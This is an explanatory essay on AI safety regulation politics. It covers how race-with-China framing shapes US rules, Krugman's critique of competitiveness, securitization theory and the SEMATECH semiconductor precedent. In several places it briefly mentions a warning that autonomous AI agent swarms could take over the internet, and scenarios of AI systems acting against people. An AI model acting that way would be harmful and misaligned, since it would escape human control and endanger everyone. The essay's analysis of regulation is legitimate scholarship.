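# How framing AI as national competitiveness reshapes the politics of safety regulation

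## What competitiveness, security and safety mean in this debate

AI safety regulation consists of binding rules meant to keep the technology from causing harm. Governments and companies also describe AI as a contest between nations, above all the United States and China, and in a contest a rule that slows domestic developers appears to help the other side. Much of the politics of AI regulation depends on whether officials treat AI as a source of possible harm or as a contest between nations.

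The two descriptions came into public conflict in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents powerful enough to take over the internet. He asked rival companies to accept outside scrutiny and slow down together. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft signalled agreement. A day later reporters asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He answered that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

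Amodei was talking about a product that can do damage, and Trump about an industry that must not fall behind. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, treated AI as a strategic asset that a rival could turn against the country. He did not want the country to "lose our edge in the global competition" with China, "because that would be a national security threat", according to a reprint of the same Associated Press story, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Trump and Johnson both allowed that some guardrails might be needed, but they differed from Amodei over what kind of reason justifies rejecting one.

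### Safety rules and how legislatures make them

There are a few kinds of AI safety rules. Testing means running a model on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, to see what it can do. Disclosure rules require a company to publish its safety practices or test results. Incident reporting rules require it to tell a regulator when something goes wrong. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the company did what it promised. Under licensing, a company may not release a model until a government gives permission.

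California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, relies mostly on disclosure and incident reporting, and none of the duties it imposes lets the state stop a release. It covers developers of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), their main duties are to publish a safety framework, post a report before releasing a new model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, adds that violations carry civil penalties. According to the legislative digest on CalMatters, incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, so officials may learn of critical incidents that voters never hear about.

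SB 53 is a fairly typical example of ordinary rule-making, in which legislators gave up some of their demands to get a law. Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. Senator Scott Wiener's new bill entered the state Senate on 7 January 2025, and committees reported in its favour in March, April and May, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB53* (2025). It adopted parts of an expert working group's report, according to DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The final votes were 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* calls the bill a strategic shift from its predecessor, which critics had attacked as heavy-handed.

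Federal agencies work in a similar way when they write rules under a statute. An agency publishes a draft and takes public comments, and since the Reagan administration presidents have required most agencies to weigh the costs of major rules against the benefits. Companies that dislike the result can sue, and a judge can strike down a rule that the agency made arbitrarily. This process is slow, which is a real objection to using it for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI's encounter with politics to two hobbits trying to rouse Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. He writes that within four years, AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI firms.

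### One testing rule under three descriptions

In September 2026, US senators including John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a federal "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that the government would gain some power to block unsafe models, that companies could challenge a block in federal court, and that states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks. The commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee,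 wanted a more specific requirement that scientists at the national laboratories test the most powerful models. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

If Congress treats the model as a product and considers a rule like Cantwell's, with testing before release, legislators set the duty, an agency with technical staff applies it and a judge hears the appeal. The relevant reasons are how likely the harm is, how severe it would be and how much it would cost to find out in advance. A company may object that three months of testing is too long, and that objection is weighed with the other reasons. What China does hardly matters, just as a car with bad brakes is no less deadly because a foreign carmaker has no brake rule.

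The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) argued in roughly this way when it joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations in a letter to the Senate on 16 September. The signatories wanted government, not the companies, to set binding standards, and they wanted mandatory independent audits. They drew on the principle that a manufacturer should not be the only judge of its own goods. But the letter also appeals to national security.

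If AI is above all an industry that must not fall behind, the rule is judged mainly by the delay its three months of testing cause. If Chinese developers don't face the same delay, that counts against the test, however useful its results might be. This is the race argument, the claim that a safety rule should be dropped, delayed or scaled back because a rival country would gain from it. The framing also changes who gets to decide. Trump's executive order of June 2026, as Garekar recounts, let companies choose whether the government would review their new models, and Johnson's preferred first step was a meeting between political leaders and the heads of the major laboratories.

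The investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made a different objection. He suspected the leading laboratories of "regulatory capture", meaning that they sought rules that would hobble newer competitors, and told them they were free to slow down by themselves. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, reports the same suspicion among Silicon Valley venture capitalists. People easily mistake this objection for the race argument, but it would apply equally if China had no AI industry.

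When a government treats a model as a strategic asset, officials who deal with security and trade controls become responsible for it. The strongest argument for or against releasing it is then what an adversary could do with it, and the evidence may be secret. In June 2026, the same month it issued the voluntary-review order, the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. According to Garekar, there was no AI safety statute to use, so the White House used export-control law, which limits sales of a technology to particular countries or buyers and did not require a vote in Congress for the ban.

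Describing AI as a security issue can also help the case for testing. Cantwell's tests would check whether AI helps with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons, and Cruz said that he was working on legislation about "biological or nuclear threats". Senators who would resist a general product-safety law may accept tests for these threats. But such a rule would be narrower, with no obvious place for a test of whether a chatbot harms children.

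### Krugman's objection

National competitiveness is the idea that countries compete as firms do, so policies should be judged by their effect on the country's position. As president, Bill Clinton described each nation as "like a big corporation competing in the global marketplace". The economist Paul Krugman argued in *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession* (1994) that this is false. A company that cannot pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country does not, and it has no bottom line to measure its performance. The trade balance is not a good substitute, because a surplus can reflect economic trouble. Mexico ran huge surpluses in the 1980s because it had to pay its foreign debts and nobody would lend to it.

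A country can also prosper without others losing. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so one company's gain tends to be the other's loss. But the United States, Europe and Japan are each other's main customers and suppliers, and American exports were only about 10 percent of the country's output. Higher productivity in Japan mainly raises Japanese wages.

Krugman then tested the idea. If foreign competition were making Americans poorer, export prices would fall relative to import prices, and American purchasing power would grow more slowly than American output. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour grew by 1.85 percent a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87 percent. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 percent. Krugman attributed 91 percent of the slowdown in purchasing power to weaker productivity growth at home. High technology did not stand out in value added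 per worker either. In 1988, a worker in electronics added $64,000 of value, slightly below the manufacturing average, while a worker in the cigarette industry added $488,000.

Krugman feared that the doctrine of competitiveness, which he considered mistaken, would lead to wasted subsidies and trade wars, and that officials committed to it would also make worse policy in fields that have little to do with trade. His example was Clinton's health-care reform, which the president had entrusted to Ira Magaziner, a consultant whose earlier work was mostly about international competition. This is the part of Krugman's argument most relevant to safety rules, since whether an AI model can help someone make a pathogen also has nothing to do with market share. Krugman also criticized economists, himself included, for using the language of competitiveness to promote good causes, because others later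 used their credibility to support bad ones.

By October 1994, events had given his fears little support. According to an essay on Krugman's work in The New York Review of Books that month, no trade war had come and protectionist measures had mostly failed. Clinton had used talk of foreign competition to sell a deficit-reduction plan that economists wanted anyway.

### When a lead might matter

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, replied to Krugman that refusing to believe in the race is a sure sign that a country will lose it (ITIF, 2011). It cited its own ranking, which put the United States last of 40 countries and regions for improvement in innovation competitiveness over a decade. Using the ranking as evidence assumes that countries are in such a race, which is the point in dispute. *The 'dangerous obsession' with cost competitiveness* offers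 a more careful defence, arguing that policy-makers never understood the word quite as Krugman assumed and that its link with protectionism was always weaker than he feared.

The reply most relevant to AI comes from trade theory that Krugman himself helped to develop. In some industries, an early lead reinforces itself. American dominance in aircraft manufacturing, for example, gave the country skilled engineers, who helped it stay dominant. Military orders during the Second World War and the early Cold War started this cycle, and American dominance outlasted them. If AI is like aircraft, a country that loses a few months early on could end up much further behind. The essay in The New York Review of Books accepts this logic but questions whether governments can identify such industries in advance and support them without being captured by influential firms.

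In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, the international relations scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020) assess how strategic a technology is by multiplying three factors. Importance is its economic or military usefulness. Externality is the extent to which firms and military organisations acting alone will neglect costs or benefits that fall on the whole nation. Nationalization is the degree to which those effects are rivalrous between nations. Because the factors multiply, a technology that scores near zero on any of them is hardly strategic. Machine guns have obvious military uses, but they do not qualify because a government can buy them easily. Basic medical research scores low because its benefits spread to rivals.

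Aircraft engines qualify as strategic assets because high development costs and steep learning curves protect the leaders. Nitrates qualified in the First World War, when a British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean supplies it needed for explosives. Ding and Dafoe also find that American officials repeatedly misjudged which assets were strategic during the rivalry with Japan in the late 1980s and 1990s, and that their policies failed to achieve the stated goals.

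AI's importance is hardly in doubt, but the race argument depends much more on whether an American lead would last and whether its benefits would stay in America. If rivals can copy a new model within months, a short testing delay does little damage, though the lead it puts at risk is also small. Krugman's reasoning suggests a further doubt about the purely economic version of the argument, since a country's living standards would depend mainly on how well its own firms and workers used AI, and much less on which country had built the best model.

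### Competitiveness and security as separate claims

Krugman exempted rivalry for status and power from his attack, writing that countries do compete for both and that faster growth raises a country's political rank. The New York Review of Books essay likewise concludes that comparisons with other countries matter little for living standards but a good deal to a nation that wants to protect others against aggression and shape world affairs.

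Claims about competitiveness and claims about security need different evidence. An opponent of a testing rule could point to lost sales, investment or talent to show that it harms competitiveness, but to show that it harms security, they would have to describe something a hostile state could do as a result. Losing the market for consumer chatbots to a friendly country would cost money without threatening anyone. The two aims can also conflict. CSET's *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* observes that export controls may deny a rival some military benefit while reducing manufacturers' revenue and competitiveness, and gives American controls on the space industry as its example of this unintended damage.

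There are honest reasons for making competitiveness and security claims together. Military research once supplied civilian industry with new technology, but by the early 1990s technology mostly flowed the other way in fields such as semiconductors and software, according to the National Research Council's *U.S.-Japan Strategic Alliances in the Semiconductor Industry* (1992). If a country lost its commercial electronics firms, its weapons might then depend on foreign suppliers. Borrus and Zysman's *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security* (1990) opens with this conclusion: "The debate on U.S. competitiveness must become a debate about national security." ITIF's *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve US Strength and Thwart China* (2024) makes the same argument about China instead of Japan. Quah (2025) points out that there is often an economic case for government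 intervention in industries that officials also want to support on security grounds.

Joining the claims also has a tactical use. Legislators can accept a loss of market share in return for other benefits, such as fewer accidents, but few want to be seen giving up protection from the nation's enemies. Scholars use the term "securitization" for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat of this kind. In his one sentence about the "edge" and the "national security threat", Johnson skips several steps that each need evidence. A test would have to slow American companies enough to matter, Chinese developers would have to overtake them in that time, and the Chinese lead would have to last long enough to be used against the United States.

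## Securitization theory: how an issue leaves ordinary politics

When Mike Johnson called the loss of an "edge" in AI a national security threat, he described a question about an industry in the language of defence. In the 1990s, researchers known as the Copenhagen School developed securitization theory to explain how politicians do this. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the standard version in their 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

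Securitization theory places public issues on a scale. At one end are non-political issues, which the state leaves alone and few people argue about. In the middle are politicized issues, such as schools or road safety, which governments decide on, fund and answer for. At the far end are securitized issues, where leaders say that something will not survive unless they act at once, and use this to justify setting aside the rules that normally bind them. Issues can move in both directions, and Wæver calls the move back desecuritization.

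A politician who tries to move an issue out of ordinary politics makes a securitizing move. The politician, called the securitizing actor, names a threat and a referent object, which is the thing the threat endangers. An audience then has to accept the claim. If it does, the actor can take extraordinary measures, such as exemptions from review, secrecy, emergency powers or a ban. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) lists five sectors in which people present issues as urgent matters of life and death: military, political, economic, societal and environmental. Floyd (2019), in *Evidence of securitization in the economic sector of security in Europe?*, points out that the Copenhagen School meant a threat to the "essential quality of existence", so "life and death" also covers a country that would keep its borders but lose its independence.

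The central idea comes from the philosophy of language. Some sentences perform an action instead of describing one, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise." Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* argued that "security" works the same way. An official who applies the word to a strike or a foreign company claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it. Earlier writers had mostly assumed that threats exist before anyone names them and that more security is always better, but Wæver dropped both assumptions. In most countries terrorism kills far fewer people than road accidents do, yet governments have used secret surveillance against terrorism while relying on measures such as speed limits to prevent road accidents.

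### A Russian warning, step by step

In late 2013 Ukraine was about to sign an association agreement with the European Union that offered it free trade. Russia wanted Ukraine in its own customs union with Belarus and Kazakhstan. Floyd uses the episode to examine what counts as securitization when both the danger and the response are economic.

The Russian government was the actor. Sergei Glazyev, President Putin's chief economic adviser, said that Russia would tighten customs procedures if Ukraine took the "suicidal step" of signing the agreement, and that Russia might stop recognising Ukraine as a state. Putin called the agreement "a major threat" to the Russian economy. They had named a threat and a referent object, the Russian economy, although Floyd thinks they really wanted to protect the customs union. The warning went to the government in Kyiv. Russia then held up Ukrainian lorries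 at customs and banned some Ukrainian products, and the gas company Gazprom threatened to call in old debts. After these measures, President Yanukovych decided not to sign, and Russia eased the sanctions for a time.

Whether the move succeeded as securitization depends on the threshold. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde set a high one, requiring an existential threat, emergency action, and a change in relations between states or other parties because someone has broken free of the rules. Mark Salter asks whether the executive gained new powers, and the Russian executive did not. Sarah Léonard asks whether a government used a policy that was new to the issue in that setting. Russia had already banned wine and mineral water from Moldova and Georgia in 2006, so Floyd concludes that the case fails this test too. Floyd's own test is easier to pass, requiring that the actor change its behaviour and justify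 the change by citing its earlier warning, as Russia did.

Floyd's test catches cases that the others miss, but it puts a customs delay in the same category as martial law. Wæver has objected that analysts who use such loose criteria may no longer be able to tell securitization from ordinary political argument. Floyd replies that the link between the warning and the action still marks a definite moment. It does, but it doesn't show how much of the usual procedure the government put aside. Anyone who wants to know what happened to a safety rule needs that information, so the stricter tests are more useful for studying regulation.

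Some securitizing moves fail outright. For decades the communist governments of Eastern Europe could call unrest a threat to the system and use force against it, with Soviet tanks in reserve. This worked as long as the ruling elite rallied behind the call for order. Wæver argues that by 1989, after years of economic failure, nobody at the centre wanted to issue that call, and the regimes collapsed from the inside. Other moves produce much discussion but little action. Oels (2012) reports that the securitization of climate change has failed by Copenhagen standards, because there is no evidence that it led to undemocratic procedures or extraordinary measures.

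### Why economic decline is a hard case

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde had trouble fitting the economy into their theory. Markets work by letting weak firms fail, so a firm cannot claim a right to survive, and "insecurity is a basic feature of life in a market economy". They make an exception where a collapse would bring down the whole system, as the failure of a major bank might. They accept that states have a claim to survival, but argue that economic trouble threatens a state's existence only when it cuts off outside supplies. Trade deficits and foreign competition don't meet that standard, even when governments complain loudly about them. They also suspect that much of what people call economic security is about survival in another sector, for instance when a government has too little money to maintain its army.

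This sharpens Krugman's point that countries, unlike firms, do not go out of business. Politicians who describe a loss of competitiveness as a matter of survival treat the country as if it could fail like a firm, while claiming the right to rescue that belongs to a state. To make the argument work, they have to link competitiveness to another sector, usually the military, which is why Johnson's sentence had to end with national security.

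Floyd thinks Copenhagen School theorists contradict themselves here. If speakers and audiences decide together what counts as a threat, theorists should not rule out any threats in advance. Politicians name threats regardless of what theorists rule out. In 2018 President Trump justified a 25 percent tariff on steel, including steel from European allies, by citing a Commerce Department finding that imported metal weakened the American industrial base. Congress had given presidents the power to impose such tariffs in 1962, so the tariff fails Salter's test because the president gained no new power, but it passes Floyd's.

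It is reasonable to say that a competitiveness claim has securitized AI only when someone with authority presents losing the lead as a danger to the country's survival or independence, and officials then set aside a procedure that would otherwise apply. A senator who votes against Cantwell's testing requirement because Chinese developers would not face it is taking a strong position within ordinary politics, since other senators can answer and voters can remove the senator. Even if Congress cancelled every state AI law for fear of China, that would be ordinary politics as long as it held the usual debates and votes.

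The June 2026 ban on two Anthropic models comes much closer to securitization, because officials cited a danger and acted without a vote in Congress. But the danger they cited was misuse of the models, not the loss of the country's lead.

The race argument can therefore defeat a safety rule without any securitization. An analyst who looks only for emergency measures would miss a bill that died in committee because its sponsors feared looking soft on China.

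### Audiences and routines

The Copenhagen School required an audience but said little about who belongs to it. According to *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, this is the main part of the theory that still needs development. Thierry Balzacq, who began publishing on the problem in 2005, treats securitization as persuasion, with an outcome that depends on the circumstances, the listeners' state of mind and the power each side brings to the exchange. His version helps explain why the same warning about China might fail one year and succeed the next, after a Chinese company has released an impressive model.

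Wæver resists the change because, he argues, if circumstances explain everything, the analyst ends up mapping every social interaction and nobody is responsible for having spoken. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, sides with Wæver but looks for a way to take circumstances seriously. Vuori separates what people do in saying something from what they bring about by saying it. A president who declares a national emergency changes what officials may lawfully do, even if the public stays calm. A senator's speech can frighten the public without changing anyone's legal duties. Orders and statutes record changes in duties, while persuasion has to be inferred from votes, polls and later behaviour.

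Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others, often grouped together as the Paris School, noticed that security work can go on without any dramatic speech. European governments, for example, have often treated migration as a danger through routine police work, surveillance and border checks. Philippe Bourbeau calls this the logic of routine and sets it beside the Copenhagen School's logic of exception. Looking only for emergency decrees would miss gradual changes, such as a licensing office adding a few more security questions to its forms every year.

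Something similar can happen to commercial regulation. According to *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), security concerns have entered areas of European rule-making where commercial motives used to dominate. Its example is the EU's AI rules, which were in preparation in 2023. Officials were still arguing over how far AI's military uses should shape rules for the whole technology, and whether the alliance with the United States should override Europe's wish to write its own rules.

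### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) describes risk as a separate logic from security. Some writers had concluded that risk was the new form of security, with exceptional measures made permanent against dangers that might never arrive. Corry's distinction is that a threat typically has someone behind it who can be deterred or defeated, while a risk consists of conditions that could lead to harm, which officials can only reduce and monitor.

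*Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation* (Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to study how Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for a changing climate. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapts the scheme to AI. The first three rows below follow the AI version, and the last row applies it to a rule requiring developers to test their models.

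| | Threat-based securitization | Risk-based securitization | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | A direct danger to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something that government can measure and adjust |
| What they call for | Defence against an outside threat | Better management and more resilience | The best balance with other goals |
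| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs and compromise |
| A testing rule for AI models | Secret tests of what an enemy could do with a model | Tests before release, with a margin for error | Tests where the benefit exceeds the cost |

Most AI safety rules belong in the two right-hand columns. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for instance, made developers of models above a certain size report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face comparable duties without anyone claiming that survival is at stake. They think AI would probably have to be securitized before government could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

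They prefer the risk approach for AI because it allows long-term planning and international cooperation. Other researchers are less comfortable with it. In *Variations of riskification*, Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) used planning documents and interviews with local officials and experts to examine how four cities in Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands prepare for floods and storms. In each city, risk language turned climate change into a technical matter of measuring, modelling and monitoring, and pushed wider social questions into the background. Rhinard and colleagues likewise found governments presenting risk-based securitization as "business as usual". The evidence comes from flood planning, where engineers have long records. AI catastrophes have no such records, so experts' estimates of them are easier to dispute, and it may be harder to keep the public out of the argument.

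Barquet and colleagues also describe what can stop securitization of either kind. Power may be divided among ministries or levels of government, so that no single group can change the whole field. People may be used to a danger and refuse to see it as existential. Established industries may resist a new description of their business. American AI policy has at least two of these obstacles, since states write their own laws and the leading companies have a lot to lose. These obstacles can also hinder ordinary safety rules.

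### When humanity is the thing under threat

In 1995 Wæver argued that the concept of security refers to the state, and that "global security" was too unclear to be useful. By 2009 he and Buzan had made room for larger claims, which they call macrosecuritizations. These describe a danger above the level of the state, and smaller security claims are framed as part of it. During the Cold War, for example, governments presented many local conflicts as part of one struggle between communism and the West. The referent object can also be humanity as a whole. Amodei's September 2026 warning about AI agents taking over the internet was close to this kind, because a takeover would harm every country.

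Buzan and Wæver also suggest that such claims tend to be weak because people are more loyal to states and civilisations than to humanity. This may be because states and civilisations have rivals to define themselves against. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recount Nathan Sears's (2023) argument that great powers may reach agreement when the danger to humanity dominates their thinking. When they see each other as the threat, they put their own power and security ahead of humanity's survival, and Sears considers this the main reason earlier attempts at macrosecuritization failed. Trump's reply to Amodei fits this pattern.

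Rivalry doesn't always have this effect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states first dismantled their biological weapons programmes out of concern for their own security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, if Washington required AI companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from Chinese theft, the same precaution would keep the weights from criminals and terrorists. National measures may help everyone if governments worry mostly about what AI could do, but governments that worry mostly about who will win are more likely to militarize the technology, spend less time on caution and distrust any agreement.

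### Whether securitization is ever desirable

Wæver's advice was "less security, more politics!" His reason was partly about power. Once officials can define an issue as security, those who run the state can use the label for their own ends, and he saw no easy way to prevent this. He also thought that security language fits some problems badly. It grew out of contests between opposing wills, where one side tries to force the other to submit, whereas most environmental damage is unintentional. The same misfit affects much of AI safety. A model that gives dangerous medical advice has no hostile government behind it, so officials who think in terms of enemies may pay more attention to China than to the model. (The argument is weaker for scenarios in which an AI system itself acts against people.)

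Wæver's main example of successful desecuritization is West German policy towards the East in the 1970s and 1980s. Willy Brandt and his successors accepted the existing borders and regimes, which took away some of the regimes' excuses for repression and opened space for trade, travel and arguments about human rights. Wæver claims that this softened the regimes, which is plausible but hard to prove. He admits that it did not itself bring about the revolutions of 1989.

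The case for securitizing an issue rests on speed and resources. Wæver quotes Buzan on the "enormous power" of national security to mobilise a society, and environmental campaigners adopted the language for that reason. Amodei says legislatures move far more slowly than AI, and someone who agrees could make the same case for emergency powers over AI companies. The drawback is that executives and security agencies take over the decision, and outsiders find it much harder to see what they are doing.

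Rita Floyd rejects a general preference for or against securitization. In her theory of just securitization, modelled on the ethics of war, emergency treatment can be right if it meets certain conditions. An early version sets three conditions. First, there must be an objective existential threat. Second, the referent object must deserve protection, which Floyd ties to human well-being. Third, the response must fit the threat, and those who order it must sincerely intend to address that threat. A government that suspended safety testing to protect its companies' market share would fail the first condition. A government that temporarily banned a model that really could help terrorists make a pathogen might satisfy all three.

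It is hard to decide who should judge an alleged emergency, because the evidence is often secret and the officials who hold it are usually the ones asking for more power. Floyd's conditions can't remove this problem, though they give courts and legislators something to check afterwards. Wæver's preference avoids it but sometimes means acting too late. A delay of several months is tolerable if a bad rule can be corrected later, and much less so if the harm is a pandemic.

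### The objection that the theory ignores real threats

*Securitisation Theory* (Eroukhmanoff, 2018), a textbook introduction, explains that politicians decide what national security policy covers, so it is not a natural given. Critics reply that a theory built on this idea gives no way to distinguish a real danger from an invented one. Under such a theory, a real Chinese plan to attack American power stations and one invented by a lobbyist would look the same if both led to emergency powers.

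The critics are right about the limit, but it weakens the theory less than they suppose. Calling an issue securitized means that a claim changed how a government handles it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells stress that this does not mean the issue truly endangers the state's survival, nor does it mean the danger is imaginary. Intelligence reports, test results and economic data have to settle that question. Wæver never supposed that words were enough. He writes that a state facing an invading army also needs the military strength to resist it.

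Whether a threat is real and how a government responds to it are separate questions. A government can respond to a genuine threat by exempting the wrong companies from the wrong rules, and a false alarm can lead to a harmless response, such as a new committee. Serious dangers also go without emergency treatment when nobody with authority speaks up or nobody believes the warning. But securitization theory alone cannot establish whether a measure was justified. That judgment also requires evidence about the danger and a moral standard such as Floyd's.

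### Four questions for any case

The theory and its revisions reduce to four questions that one can ask about semiconductors or telecoms as easily as about AI.

1. Who made the claim? A president who warns of a threat can set officials to work, while a company executive has to persuade someone first and may profit from the result. It also matters whether the speaker said that the country, an industry or humanity was in danger.
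2. Who accepted it? Legislators accept a claim by voting and judges by upholding a measure, while officials may simply start to apply it. These audiences can disagree, and a claim that convinces a security agency may still lose in court.
3. What did the government exempt or forbid? The answer should name the rule and the procedure that would otherwise have applied. If a safety rule fell in an ordinary vote, the race argument may still have defeated it, but without securitization.
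4. What later returned to ordinary politics? Emergency measures can expire, courts can strike them down, and legislatures can replace them with statutes after public hearings. Sometimes a measure ends and the power behind it stays. The ban on the Anthropic models has ended, for example, but the export-control law behind it is still in force.

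## Semiconductors: subsidies, exemptions from review and export controls

In 1985 Japan replaced the United States as the world's leading producer of semiconductors. American chipmakers first treated the loss as a trade dispute, accusing Japanese firms of dumping, or selling goods abroad below a fair price. In September 1986 the two governments signed the US-Japan Semiconductor Trade Agreement, in which Japan promised to stop the dumping. In a side letter that both governments kept secret at the time, Japan also acknowledged the American industry's hope that foreign firms would win a fifth of the Japanese market within five years. In April 1987 President Reagan decided that Japan was not keeping its promises and put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million worth of Japanese goods.

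The agreement helped chipmakers but raised the price of memory chips for American computer makers, which were competing with Japanese computer makers. An appeal to national competitiveness could have supported either industry.

In February 1987, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, argued that American forces win through better technology, that this technology runs on advanced chips, and that a country without a leading chip industry would have to buy them abroad. Its main recommendation was a research consortium of government and industry, which became SEMATECH. In its final report to the Defense Department, SEMATECH (1997) quotes the board's judgment that American leadership in chip manufacturing was "rapidly eroding" and that dependence on foreign suppliers was an "unacceptable situation".

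Chip and computer companies founded SEMATECH in August 1987, and Congress agreed that December, in the annual defence bill, to help pay for it. According to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, the government expected to give $100 million a year for five years, and the member companies had to provide at least half the budget. Congress justified the grants by citing the country's "economic and security interests". The Pentagon paid the government's share, but the companies chose the research because Congress limited the department's power to change the programme.

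Congress debated whether to fund Sematech. According to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, some people thought the government should not directly promote individual companies or even the whole industry, while others, including the Pentagon and many chipmakers, thought Japan's government-financed research left no choice. Before Congress decided, the Senate Commerce Committee requested a study from the Congressional Budget Office, *The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (1987).

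The first subsidies came with an exemption. The U.S. Code excluded SEMATECH's agreement with the Pentagon from the usual rules for administering federal contracts. The exemption did not concern safety, and SEMATECH still had independent auditors and regular GAO reviews. But its final report praised Congress and successive administrations for their "willingness to forego traditional regulatory burdens". In 2024, chipmakers asked for similar flexibility on environmental review.

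### Did SEMATECH cause the recovery?

American chipmakers overtook their Japanese rivals in world market share in 1992. In a report, SEMATECH called itself "a resounding success" and compared the government's $848 million with the $34.7 billion in taxes paid by its member companies. The comparison counts all of those taxes, as if the companies would have paid none without the consortium. The same report gives most of the credit for the recovery in chips to the companies' own employees. It gives SEMATECH more credit for the gains of chip-equipment makers, which received about 60 percent of the consortium's resources. Jerry Hutcheson, who ran the market research firm VLSI Research, thought those gains had "got to be" SEMATECH's doing.

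GAO's *Federal Research*, from July 1992, was more cautious. It found that the decline in market share seemed to have stopped but that SEMATECH's share of the credit was unclear. It expected American equipment to match Japan's, not to take the lead as the founders had promised. Japanese factories still made chips more cheaply because fewer of their chips were faulty.

SEMATECH had also changed its spending plans. It had intended to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mainly on its own factory. In 1989 an internal study found that its members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced plants from American suppliers, so SEMATECH moved money to those suppliers. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that critics took the change as evidence of failure, while many chip executives thought the consortium was now on the right track.

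The recovery in chips had other causes too. Berkeley Lab's *Science and Technology in a Competitive World* mentions tougher Korean competition from 1989, which cut Japanese sales and profits, and the end of Japan's advantage in cheap borrowing. American firms had also moved out of memory chips and into microprocessors, where they were strong. SEMATECH probably did help the equipment makers, since 23 of the 26 supplier executives GAO interviewed said relations with its member companies had improved. It's much harder to credit SEMATECH with the recovery in chips, because nobody can observe how the industry would have done without it.

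Even if SEMATECH had clearly succeeded, it would have been unclear how much of the benefit stayed in the country. GAO noted that several members were building advanced plants in Europe or Asia, and that IBM was developing memory chips with Toshiba of Japan and Siemens of Germany. It warned that better technology for American manufacturers would not necessarily bring more American jobs. It also found that the government had set no criteria for ending its support. SEMATECH's board voted in 1994 to do without federal money, and the last appropriation came in fiscal year 1996.

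### A campaign against toxic chemicals

Chip plants use poisonous gases such as arsine and phosphine, and solvents that can harm workers' reproductive health. A preliminary Johns Hopkins University study of IBM chip workers found a high rate of miscarriages, as had a 1986 study at a Digital factory in Massachusetts. Campaigners saw the consortium SEMATECH as a way to change how the whole industry made chips. SEMATECH needed support in Congress because its funding was up for renewal in 1992 and one of its 14 members, LSI Logic, had announced it was leaving.

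The Campaign for Responsible Technology, an alliance of community, labour and environmental groups, asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal and budget item for SEMATECH. It argued partly on competitive grounds. Its coordinator, Rand Wilson, said in The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* that a nontoxic chip was "the thing that's going to make the US competitive". In August 1991 the group asked SEMATECH which dangerous substances it used and got no answer. In September SEMATECH broke off the dialogue after a local organiser criticised it in the press. In November SEMATECH said it was open to talks, on the same day the group published its letters to two members of Congress.

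The campaign partly succeeded. *High-Risk High-Tech* (Paterson, 1993) reports that Congress set aside $10 million of SEMATECH's budget for research into an environmentally benign chip after campaigners lobbied Ron Dellums, a California Democrat. That was about a tenth of SEMATECH's usual annual federal grant. Paterson also reports that the legislation required SEMATECH to consult environmental and labour groups on how to spend the money.

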